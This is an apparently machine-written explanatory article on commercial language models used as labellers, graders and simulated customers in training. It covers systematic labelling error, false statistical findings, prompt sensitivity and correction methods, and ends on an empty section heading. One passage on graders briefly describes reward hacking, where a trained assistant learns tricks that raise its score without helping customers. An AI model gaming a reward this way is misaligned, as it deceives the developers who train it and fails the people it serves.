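# Commercial language models as labellers and simulated users in AI training: errors, customisation costs and unequal access

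## How language models label data and play users in training

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow. Most people know these models as chatbots, but developers and researchers also use them to build other models. They have one model sort examples into categories, mark answers or write the messages a customer might send, then use the results to train or test a second model. The first model is often commercial, meaning that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs it as a paid service and does not publish it. Using a commercial model costs far less than hiring people, but models trained on its output also learn its mistakes.

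Recent work on customer-service assistants covers nearly every step of this process, so the example here is one that answers complaints about late parcels, lost luggage and double charges.

### Prompts, tokens and weights

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Some companies publish the weights, as Meta does for its Llama models and Alibaba for many of its Qwen models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, keep a copy and run them on their own or rented machines. The owner of a commercial model keeps the weights private, and outsiders use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the company's computers and get text back. The program identifies itself with a key, a string of characters, and the company charges the account linked to that key.

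The text sent to the model is called the prompt. It usually combines fixed instructions (assign this complaint one label: delivery, damage, billing or other) with text that changes, in this case the complaint. The company bills by the token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, put 100 words at roughly 120 to 150 tokens, so 10,000 complaints of that length contain about 1.2 to 1.5 million tokens. Each prompt repeats the instructions, and a page of instructions can easily add more tokens than the complaints do.

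Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas prompting does not. In fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of the text a model should produce and adjusts the weights to make such text more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task without needing an example to copy. Each attempt gets a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning pushes a model towards particular words, one token at a time, while training on feedback works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

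### Four jobs in building one assistant

Suppose the developer starts with the same kind of data as *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did, public complaints that customers had sent to companies' accounts on X. The complaints are unsorted, so somebody has to mark which concern deliveries and which concern refunds or, given two possible replies to a complaint, which reply is better. A language model that does this is called a labeller. The developer uses its labels as training targets, adjusting the assistant until it reproduces the labeller's categories or favours the replies the labeller picked. The assistant therefore learns the labeller's errors as if they were correct.

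*RLTHF* (2025) shows that how well a language model labels data depends a great deal on what it labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better of two texts throughout two public datasets, and new models were trained on its picks. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, the resulting model's answers had a win rate of 49.2% in comparisons, against 55.7% for a model trained on human choices. On a dataset of summaries, the rates were 59.2% and 60.2%.

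A developer can also have a model decide which examples to keep. Ng and colleagues turned their raw complaints into 14,373 candidate cases and checked them for coherence, plausibility, specificity and fit with their category. Of these, 86.68% passed, and the researchers chose 2,500 of those by hand. They also hand-picked the conversations used to train their assistant. A developer with more data or fewer staff can have a commercial model make these selections instead. The model's judgements then determine what goes into the training data, even though they aren't recorded there. If the model rejects rambling complaints as incoherent, for example, the assistant gets little practice with customers who ramble.

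A model that marks the assistant's answers is called a grader. Its marks can be used in two ways, one of which is to score the final test. Ng and colleagues had GPT-5 score each finished conversation from 1 to 5 on how the assistant treated the customer, how it ran the process and whether the remedy fitted the complaint. Fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 2.95 to 3.58, slightly above the 3.44 that GPT-5 scored as an assistant. No human service staff took the test, so the scores compare the models with one another but not with a competent employee.

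Language models also grade conversations during training itself, where the mark becomes a reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant trained by reinforcement learning in conversation with a simulated user. In one version of the experiment, a separate open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored each of the assistant's turns. A commercial model can also provide the rewards. *MIMESIS* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to score customer-support conversations, although the model being trained was the simulated customer. If the reward is only a number, it comes without an explanation, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. That can include tricks that raise the score without helping the customer, which researchers call reward hacking.

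Old transcripts are of limited use for teaching an assistant to hold a conversation, because the customer in a transcript is replying to what somebody else wrote. So developers have a language model, called the simulated user, write the customer's side. In *CXBench* (2026), a test for customer-service agents (assistants that can also use tools such as databases), OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini plays the customer. Its prompt contains private facts about the case, which the agent can learn only by asking or by looking in the business records it has permission to use. The simulated customer receives the agent's messages and any draft form that needs its approval, but not the agent's database searches.

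A simulated user's messages create the situations an assistant meets, and seemingly minor choices about the user's manner change those situations a good deal. In a study by Ng and colleagues, simulated customers open with a complaint and reveal the rest of their story bit by bit, depending on how the assistant responds. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first turn in 92% of these conversations, when less than a fifth of the customer's story had come out. Assistants scored higher on treatment, process and remedy when the researchers gave them the whole story at the start. Training an assistant only with customers who tell everything at once would do little to teach it to ask for missing details.

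### Random and systematic error

Language models sometimes make errors in all four jobs. Fang and colleagues separate random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which leans in a consistent direction or is concentrated in particular kinds of text. The type of error matters more than the error rate, as a made-up case shows.

Take 1,000 complaints, each with two possible replies. One reply asks the customer what happened and the other offers a voucher straight away. Customers would in truth prefer the question in 700 cases and the voucher in 300. Two labellers each get 250 of the 1,000 wrong, but one errs at random, flipping a quarter of each group, while the other errs only in favour of vouchers:

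- Random error: the question wins 700 − 175 + 75 = 600 times, the voucher 400 times.
- Systematic error: the question wins 700 − 250 = 450 times, the voucher 550 times.

Both labellers are 75% accurate. The assistant still learns to ask when the random labeller is used, though the signal is weaker, and the developer can compensate with more complaints. With the leaning labeller, it learns to hand out vouchers, and training on 100,000 complaints would only reinforce that mistake. Labelling everything five times with the same model and taking the majority doesn't fix this either, because it removes only the part of the error that changes from run to run.

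Even a labeller that is 95% accurate can reverse the result when the true split is close. It makes fifty mistakes in 1,000 labels, and if customers prefer the question by 520 to 480, fifty mistakes against the question make it lose by 470 to 530. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) use the same 95% figure in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* to warn researchers who use such labels in statistical estimates.

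Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from models is low-noise and high-bias. People share biases too, so the rule should not carry much weight by itself, but the results in *RLTHF* fit it. *RLTHF* obtained human labels for a selected 6 to 7% of the examples and used them to correct GPT-4o's labels for the rest. Training on the corrected labels worked better than training on a fully human-labelled dataset. Choosing the same number of examples for human labelling at random gave worse results than selecting them, as one would expect if GPT-4o's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of case.

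Simulated users can also differ systematically from real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations with a card-delivery agent at Nubank, a large digital bank in Brazil. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. Running more of the same simulations would not have closed this gap.

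This kind of bias does less damage if it affects every version of the agent equally, because the developer mostly wants to know which version is better. Nubank's main simulator, a commercial product named Snowglobe, produced the same best and worst of four agent versions as the real conversations, but swapped the middle two. In a simpler simulator, the team prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customer and make up the tool results. That simulator ranked the version that did best in real conversations last. The comparison covered only four versions. GPT-4.1-mini also graded both the real and the simulated conversations, so the agreement between the rankings doesn't show whether its grades were accurate.

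### Why developers do this, and what came before

The most obvious reason to use a language model as a labeller is price. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading commercial model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 with human labellers and less than $1,000 with a model. API fees don't include the hours spent writing prompts and checking results, and Fang and colleagues point out that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for a small project.

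For conversations, time matters as much as money. Nubank's simulator produced 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average, and no real customer had to deal with an unfinished agent. The team needed 21.2 days per version for the card-delivery agent and 4.4 for its successor, which it developed with simulation. Some of that gain presumably came from having already built ten versions. In a live test with real customers, the successor's satisfaction score was 36.69 points above the old agent's. The case for simulation is stronger still in reinforcement learning, which needs many conversations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that real users are too unpredictable and too few to supply them. They add that when the simulated user does not behave like a person, the agent adapts to the simulator's quirks.

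Researchers were looking for cheaper ways to label data long before chatbots. Social scientists counted words from fixed lists, and later trained small classifiers on examples that people had labelled. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested a cheap alternative to expert labellers, using non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They tried five language tasks, such as judging the emotion in a text or which of two events came first. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* reports high agreement between the non-experts' labels and existing expert labels on all five.

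Simulated users built from recorded data date back to at least 1997, according to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018). The best-known rule-based design came in 2007 from Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. Their simulated user had a goal, unknown to the system under training, and an agenda of things to say and find out, which the program updated after every turn. The simulator needed no recorded conversations, and the system trained with it performed well in a study with human subjects. A follow-up, *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, called training the agenda on real conversations an important next step. Writing the rules by hand took a lot of work and expert knowledge of the domain, and more of both for harder tasks, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement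 Learning Methods* (2022). The 2018 overview calls the gap between simulated and human users the major limitation of the approach.

Training on a language model's judgements began to spread in 2022, when Anthropic published its Constitutional AI method. A language model compared pairs of answers using written principles, and its choices replaced human ones in training. Lambert credits that work with introducing the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" and starting the wider practice.

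A prompt to a commercial model can now replace both crowd workers and rule-based user simulators, but the model is harder to preserve than a simulator. A laboratory that saved its simulator's code could run it again years later, whereas a commercial model may change without notice, as Fang and colleagues warn, and its owner controls who has access.

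## Labels for statistics: 37 social science tasks repeated with 18 models

Social scientists use language models to label data for statistical analysis. A political scientist might have a model mark each sentence in two parties' manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether one party has a larger share of right-wing sentences. Anyone who also has human labels for the same sentences can run the test with each set of labels and see whether the model's errors changed the result. The effect of labelling errors is harder to check in an assistant trained on a model's labels, because many other things shape its behaviour.

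In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. The tasks included spotting humour, misinformation and hate speech, and judging the political leaning of a tweet. Two of the 18 models were OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the other 16 were open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The researchers used five to seven prompts per task, some from earlier studies and some of their own, and collected 13 million labels.

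The researchers dropped texts on which the human labellers disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. They then drew up 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". They tested whether each difference was statistically significant, once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A difference counted as significant if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the two groups were really alike.

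### How often the conclusions were wrong

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive: only the model's labels show a significant difference | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Missed effect: only the human labels show one | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Wrong direction: both show one, in opposite directions | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

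The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two rates cover the rest. The overall risk is half the sum of the three, so it gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight. GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of the 18 models. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open-weight model, had the highest and did hardly better than random labels.

Paying for GPT-4o barely reduced the overall risk compared with using the larger open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which had risks of 31.5% and 31.6%. Increasing model size also had diminishing benefits. Going from 1 to 8 billion weights cut the Llama models' risk by 13.6 percentage points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by another 5.

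Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was usually wrong. GPT-4o's estimates missed the true size by 41% on average, and the worst model's by 77%. GPT-4o's estimate was within 10% of the true size for only 2.7% of the effects its labels correctly detected.

Labels picked at random carry no information, so they miss nearly every real effect, but they also rarely create a false one (8% in the table). GPT-4o's labels carry plenty of information, yet they produced three times as many false positives. Such an increase would come from systematic error that falls more heavily on one of the two groups, rather than from random error.

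### How an accurate labeller creates a false difference

Two numbers describe a labeller that gives yes-or-no answers. Sensitivity is the share of texts truly in the category that the labeller marks as being in it. Specificity is the share of texts outside the category that it correctly leaves out. If the true share of texts in the category is *p*, the labels will show

observed share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

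The first term counts the true cases that the labeller catches, and the second counts the false alarms.

Suppose that 20% of the sentences in each of two manifestos are truly right-wing on economics. The labeller catches 90% of these in both. Party B writes more about business, however, and the labeller mistakes some neutral sentences about business for right-wing ones. Its specificity is 0.95 for Party A and 0.85 for Party B:

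- Party A: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 22%
- Party B: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.18 + 0.12 = 30%

The labels show an eight-point gap between the parties that does not exist. Accuracy is 94% for Party A and 86% for Party B, or 90% overall if the manifestos are equally long. A researcher who checked only overall accuracy would probably be satisfied.

Labelling more sentences makes matters worse, because the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number:

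| Sentences per party | Typical 95% interval for the gap | Chance of a "significant" result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 to 20 points | 25% |
| 1,000 | 4 to 12 points | 98% |
| 10,000 | 7 to 9 points | nearly 100% |

Cheap labels make it easy to use samples of 10,000. At that size, a small bias that would have gone unnoticed in a modest sample looks like a firm finding.

The same labeller can also hide or reverse a real difference. If 29% of Party A's sentences and 20% of Party B's were truly right-wing, the labels would show about 30% for both. If Party A's true share were 25%, the labels would show 26% for Party A and 30% for Party B, which puts the wrong party ahead. Errors do less harm when their rates are the same for both parties. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, every true gap shrinks to 0.8 of its size (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), so researchers may miss some real differences, but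 the errors do not create false ones.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) also shows, with a simulated medical study, that more accurate labels can give a worse estimate. Labellers read 10,000 invented patient records for signs of a drug's side effect, and the drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the regression. A labeller that was 85% accurate and erred at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate, but missed more cases in one treatment group than in the other, gave 0.37 and 1.43. Yang and Wang chose these error rates, so the simulation shows only that non-random errors can distort results this way. Baumann and colleagues found evidence of such distortion in the 37 tasks, where several models produced more wrong conclusions on some tasks than equally accurate labels with random errors would have.

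### What predicted the errors

Borderline results were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, narrowly missing statistical significance, the models' labels gave a significant result nearly 70% of the time. Some disagreement near the threshold is harmless, because the human labels are themselves a sample and a result just short of significance may reflect a real difference. Baumann and colleagues reran their analysis to allow for this uncertainty, and their risk estimates stayed largely the same. Errors also remained common for hypotheses far from the threshold.

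The researchers then fitted a regression to see which features of a test were associated with wrong conclusions. It explained only 15% of the variation in errors, so a researcher usually could not have told in advance which conclusions would fail. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of the explained variation, the choice of task for 20.8%, distance from the significance threshold for 10.2%, and the labeller's accuracy for only 7.7%.

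Researchers commonly rely on high accuracy and agreement among human labellers as checks, but both were weak safeguards against wrong conclusions. On an essay classification task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Tasks on which people agreed perfectly were no safer than the others. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied widely by task, from 5% for spotting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology.

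### Whether the wording of the prompt matters

Baumann and colleagues also asked how easily a dishonest researcher could get a desired result by trying several models and prompts and reporting only one combination. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a true difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where there was a true difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to "a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the figures come from varying both the prompt and the model, with up to 18 models and about a hundred combinations per hypothesis. With only the seven best models, the rates for inventing and hiding an effect fell to about 70%. These rates are still far too high, which is why they want researchers to name their models and prompts before the analysis and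 report every combination they tried.

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about prompts. They had GPT rate 300 excerpts from US presidents' State of the Union speeches on ten qualities, such as patriotic rhetoric, using 100 versions of the prompt, including one of 32 words and another of 563 words in mock-Shakespearean English. The ratings correlated with those from the standard prompt at an average of 0.76 to 0.98, depending on the quality. They also compared GPT's labels with human ones on more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks and found a median accuracy of about 85% for the best models. Two of the three researchers did this work at OpenAI, and the software they present sends its texts to OpenAI's API, which is a reason to seek outside confirmation but not to dismiss such a broad test.

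The findings disagree mostly because the teams measured different things. A correlation can stay high even when a comparison between groups goes wrong. Suppose ratings vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a new prompt adds 10 points to every speech by one of two equally large parties. The two sets of ratings still correlate at about 0.99, but the gap between the parties changes by 10 points. The high correlations therefore don't show that a statistical conclusion would hold with a different prompt.

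The regression on the 37 tasks did not measure the effect of rewording a prompt, so it cannot settle whether the reassuring view is right. Prompt choices accounted for only about 0.1% of the explained variation, but those choices were whether the prompt included worked examples and whether its instructions were brief or detailed.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) gave four 2026 models (GPT 5.4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and a smaller version of each) the codebooks, or written labelling instructions, from three sets of economics experiments. One task was to decide whether a player's chat message contained a promise, and the other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking. On the two reasoning tasks, GPT 5.4 matched the human labels for 47% and 50% of the messages with one-line instructions, and for 81% on both with the full codebook. On the promise task,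 the codebook's definitions made little difference, but definitions and worked examples together raised the match from 73% to 88%.

Changes in wording had far less effect. Without worked examples, translating the prompts into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point for all four models. Layout also hardly mattered when the prompt contained the full codebook. With one-line instructions, the smallest model was more sensitive to layout and framing, though no change helped consistently. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that earlier reports of sensitivity to prompt changes mostly reflect instructions with too little detail or weak models, and their data fit that explanation. They add that codebooks in experimental economics are unusually precise and that those in other fields are often less detailed.

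Most of the work of customisation is therefore deciding what the instructions should say. A developer who wants good labels has to define the categories, settle the boundary cases and collect examples, as they would for human labellers, but can worry less about phrasing. Good instructions don't remove the statistical problem, however. Even with everything in the codebook, GPT 5.4 disagreed with the human labels on 12 to 18% of messages on which two people had agreed. The low end of that range is still above the 10% error rate of the labeller in the manifesto example.

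Better instructions also have limited effect when the answer isn't in the text. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read about 10,000 comments by baseball fans and predict how each fan had rated the day from 0 to 10. Hong and colleagues, who work for a text-analysis company, argue that Asirvatham and colleagues varied only the language around the task. Hong and colleagues' customised prompt changed the procedure by telling the model to look for an overall verdict first and not to lower the rating for small complaints. With GPT-4.1, the share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating rose from 67% to 69%. Switching to the newer GPT-5.2 erased the gain.

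Accuracy depended far more on the kind of comment. Predictions fell within one point of the fan's rating for 83 to 86% of clearly positive comments, but for only 42 to 44% of those that mentioned problems such as queues or parking. Fans often complained about these problems and still rated the day highly, so the predictions were too low. This is the same error as in the manifesto example, but in a real dataset. If two stadiums had equally happy fans but one had longer queues, the labels would probably rank that stadium lower.

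### Disagreement between newer models

The best models in the 37-task study date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models have replaced them and should make fewer errors, but the choice of labeller still matters. In work published in 2026, Camuffo and colleagues found that the choice of model, the phrasing of the prompt and similar decisions could move labels in business research by 12 to 85 percentage points.

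Yang and Wang compared models that get similar scores on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Among models that answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. They then repeated two published studies with eight open-weight models as labellers. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in US primary schools. Human markers' scores had put the programme's effect on pupils' social studies essays at 0.44. The estimates based on the models' scores were all positive, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores tracked the human ones most closely did not give the estimate nearest to 0.44.

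The other study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. In the original study, people hired online labelled the reports, and their labels showed that it does. Labels from some of the eight models showed the same pattern, but labels from two suggested the opposite. Two models with opposite results gave different labels to about half of the reports. It is hard to say which labels were right, because attributing news is a matter of judgement and the original labellers could also have been wrong. Readers of a paper that used only one of these models would not see this disagreement.

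Ordinary margins of error leave out this uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge the safety of answers that chatbots, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave to risky requests. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wording that affected the three judges differently, so a change in wording that makes little difference with one model may matter with another. In this test and in one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what a paper would normally report. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Researchers still need human labels to find mistakes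 that all three judges share.

Models can match the opinions of different demographic groups about equally well. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, studied labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, on which people often disagree. They checked whether GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash sided with labellers of a particular gender, race or level of education. The differences were at most about five percentage points, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to another. These results don't show that the models are equally accurate on texts written by different groups, which a comparison between those groups' texts requires.

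### Correcting the labels with human ones

Checking a model's labels against human labels is an obvious safeguard, but many researchers skip it. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on language models as labellers. Of the 85 that recommended using models this way, 48 did not address validation.

The team tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing only some of the model's labels with human ones hardly helped, and false positives stayed at 30 to 38%. Discarding the model's labels and using 100 human ones instead brought false positives down to around 10%. Part of that drop occurs because the sample is so small that only a very large difference would be detected. In the manifesto example, with 50 sentences from each party, the margin of error is about 16 points.

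Statistical corrections try to keep the model's large sample and remove its bias. One of them, design-based supervised learning, starts with people labelling a random selection of the texts. In a simplified version, texts without a human label keep the model's label, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each text with a human label gets

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ share of texts with human labels

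If people label a random tenth of the texts, each disagreement between the person and the model counts ten times, because the checked text also represents nine others that nobody checked. If the human labels are correct, the average of the corrected values is then right in the long run, however biased the model is.

Suppose each party has 1,000 sentences, 100 of them with human labels. In Party B's 100, the model on average wrongly labels 12 sentences as right-wing and misses 2 that are, a net overcount of 10 points. Subtracting this from the model's 30% gives 20%. For Party A, the overcount is 4 − 2 = 2 points, so 22% also becomes 20% and the false gap between the parties disappears.

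The correction widens the margin of error because it depends on only 100 human labels per party. In this example, the corrected estimate of the gap has a margin of about 9 points, compared with 11 for the human labels alone and 4 for the uncorrected labels. A real gap of 8 points would go undetected more often than not.

Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off across their tasks. A related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average, with an overall risk of about 20%. When people could label only very few texts, adding a strong model's labels reduced the risk.

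A correction helps more when the model and the human labellers disagree less often, because their disagreements make the corrected estimate noisy. Better model labels therefore allow narrower margins of error for the same number of human labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tried to improve the labels by combining several open-weight models. On three datasets, they found that the choice of labeller could reverse the direction of a result. Design-based supervised learning restored valid estimates but made them less precise. Labels from the combined models recovered much of the lost precision, though the researcher still has to pay for the human labels.

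## Models trained on labels from larger models

Social scientists who label texts with a language model usually want a count or an average, which they can correct using some human labels. Many developers instead use the model's labels to train a small classifier, a model that only assigns categories and is cheap enough to run on millions of texts. The classifier can repeat the language model's mistakes on texts that nobody has checked.

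### Four classification tasks

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, measured how training on a larger model's labels affects a classifier's consistency. They trained RoBERTa-base, a 2019 classifier with about 125 million weights, on human labels and, separately, on labels from two open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, sort products into shop categories, identify the political stance of manifesto texts and separate hate speech from merely offensive tweets. They trained each classifier five times and counted how many test texts got the same answer every time.

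| Task | Accuracy: human labels | 3B labels | 7B labels | Same answer in all five runs: human labels | 3B labels | 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Products | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 89% | 47% | 77% |

Film reviews were easy enough to classify that the source of the labels hardly mattered. On manifestos, labels from even the larger labeller lowered the classifier's accuracy by 12 points, and fewer than a third of the texts received the same category in all five runs. A developer who trained the classifier only once would not notice this instability.

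Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that the labeller and the classifier both did worst on rare categories. Macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight however few texts it contains, fell by 19 points on the tweets with the 7B labels, while accuracy fell by 7. Accuracy also levelled off earlier with generated labels as Lu and Smith added training texts. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar plateau for training texts written by a language model, and attributes it to the texts' lack of variety.

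These labellers are weak by current standards, so a commercial model would probably do less damage. With the 3B labels, accuracy on manifestos was the same in all five runs even though half of the individual answers changed, which looks odd.

### Why patterned mistakes survive training

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to make the labels it receives more probable. Suppose it meets *n* complaints that look alike to it, and *k* of them carry the label "billing". If the classifier gives "billing" a probability of *q* for such complaints, its training loss is

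loss = −*k* log *q* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest when *q* = *k*/*n*, the share of these complaints labelled "billing". The classifier outputs the more probable label, which is then the label most of these complaints received.

Now take 1,000 complaints that are all really about delivery, 200 of which mention a refund. Two labellers each mislabel 200 of the 1,000 as billing:

- Random errors: a fifth of the complaints get the wrong label, whether or not they mention a refund. "Delivery" has an 80% majority in both groups, so the classifier gets all 1,000 right.
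- Patterned errors: the labeller mislabels 180 of the 200 refund complaints and only 20 of the other 800. "Billing" has a 90% majority among refund complaints, so the classifier gets all 200 of those wrong and the other 800 right.

Both sets of labels are 80% accurate. Training removes the random errors, but it turns a 90% error rate on refund complaints into 100%.

Random labelling errors average out only when there are enough similar examples, and rare categories often have too few. If a labeller errs at random 40% of the time, the majority of labels for a rare complaint will be wrong about 32% of the time with five examples, but almost never with 500. A classifier that trains long enough may also memorise individual wrong labels. When the labels for similar texts are almost evenly split, a slight difference between training runs can change the classifier's answer, which probably explains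 some of the instability.

Lu and Smith describe the same problem with an approximate formula:

expected error ≈ distance from the true labels to the labeller's + distance from the labeller's to the classifier's

More training data shrinks only the second distance, so the classifier's accuracy levels off once the first dominates.

Language models' errors tend to follow patterns. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, had Llama-3-70B label the relationships between words in sentences. About half of its labels were wrong, but the error rate varied widely by category, and the mistakes often reflected real connections between categories. Two other language models made similar mistakes.

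### Attempts to repair the labels

Lu and Smith first tried to correct labelling errors by having human labels replace those about which the 7B model was most uncertain. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the four tasks, although macro-F1 improved on manifestos and tweets. This method misses wrong labels that the model gave with high confidence.

Lu and Smith got much better results by asking the labeller several times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and using a human label whenever its answers changed. Accuracy on manifestos rose from 71.5% to 81.6%, and the share of stable answers rose from 30% to 82%, the same as with human labels. But repeated labelling reduces the savings, and some of the improvement comes from the human labels.

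Agreement between different models can replace some human labelling. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained a model to match text to accounting rules, using 4,930 examples on which three language models agreed. The results did not differ significantly from those of training on 1,616 human-labelled examples. However, part of the test used only 25 rules, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

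A labeller can also give several possible answers instead of guessing one. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, asked GPT-3.5 for every label that might apply. On three tasks, the share of texts whose answer included the correct label rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. They then trained a small model on these lists, weighting the candidates equally at first and gradually favouring those that the model's own predictions supported. This works because small models tend to learn common, easy patterns before the exceptions.

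The method beat training on single labels in all six tasks. On a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the better version raised accuracy from 81.0% to 87.8%, but training on human labels gave 97.8%. On banking queries, the best result was 76.3%, against 93.3% with human labels. On two other tasks, the results almost matched those from human labels.

Ye and colleagues modelled the labeller's errors without changing the labeller itself. Their program identifies texts whose labels fit badly with the rest, collects candidate labels from similar texts and trains a second model to estimate which is correct. This improved a small classifier's performance by an average of about 7%. The method relies on similar texts having better labels, so it would probably work poorly on the refund complaints, where nearly all the similar texts are also mislabelled.

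### Tasks where the labels were good enough

For some tasks, the larger model's labels need no repair. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B to label 11,451 tweets for what works out to about 45 cents. Four small classifiers trained on these labels reached about 98% of the F1 score they achieved when trained on 1,497 human labels.

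The task was easy to define. A tweet counted as relevant only if it described a specific threat, such as a named virus or an attack on a named victim. Two experts labelling independently agreed on nearly all the tweets, and the researchers dropped the 103 on which the experts disagreed, which also removed hard cases from the test. Even on this task, adding more generated labels helped little. Training one classifier on over seven times as many generated labels raised its F1 score from 0.924 to 0.931, still below the 0.954 it reached with human labels.

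Large numbers of generated labels can also be better training data than fewer human labels on a contentious task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments without flagging ordinary criticism of immigration policy. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 labels from crowdworkers cost $316. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on the crowdworkers' labels on a test set labelled by people.

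The task was easier when the prompt split the decision in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With a single overall question, GPT-5.2 marked 30% of the comments as hostile, compared with 22% with two questions, and its advantage over human labels disappeared. The human labels were also a modest standard, since only one crowdworker had labelled each training comment and crowdworkers often disagreed. GPT-5.2 with the two-question prompt was the only labeller whose classifiers matched the human balance between false alarms and missed cases. The others flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition.

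### When the labeller also marks the test

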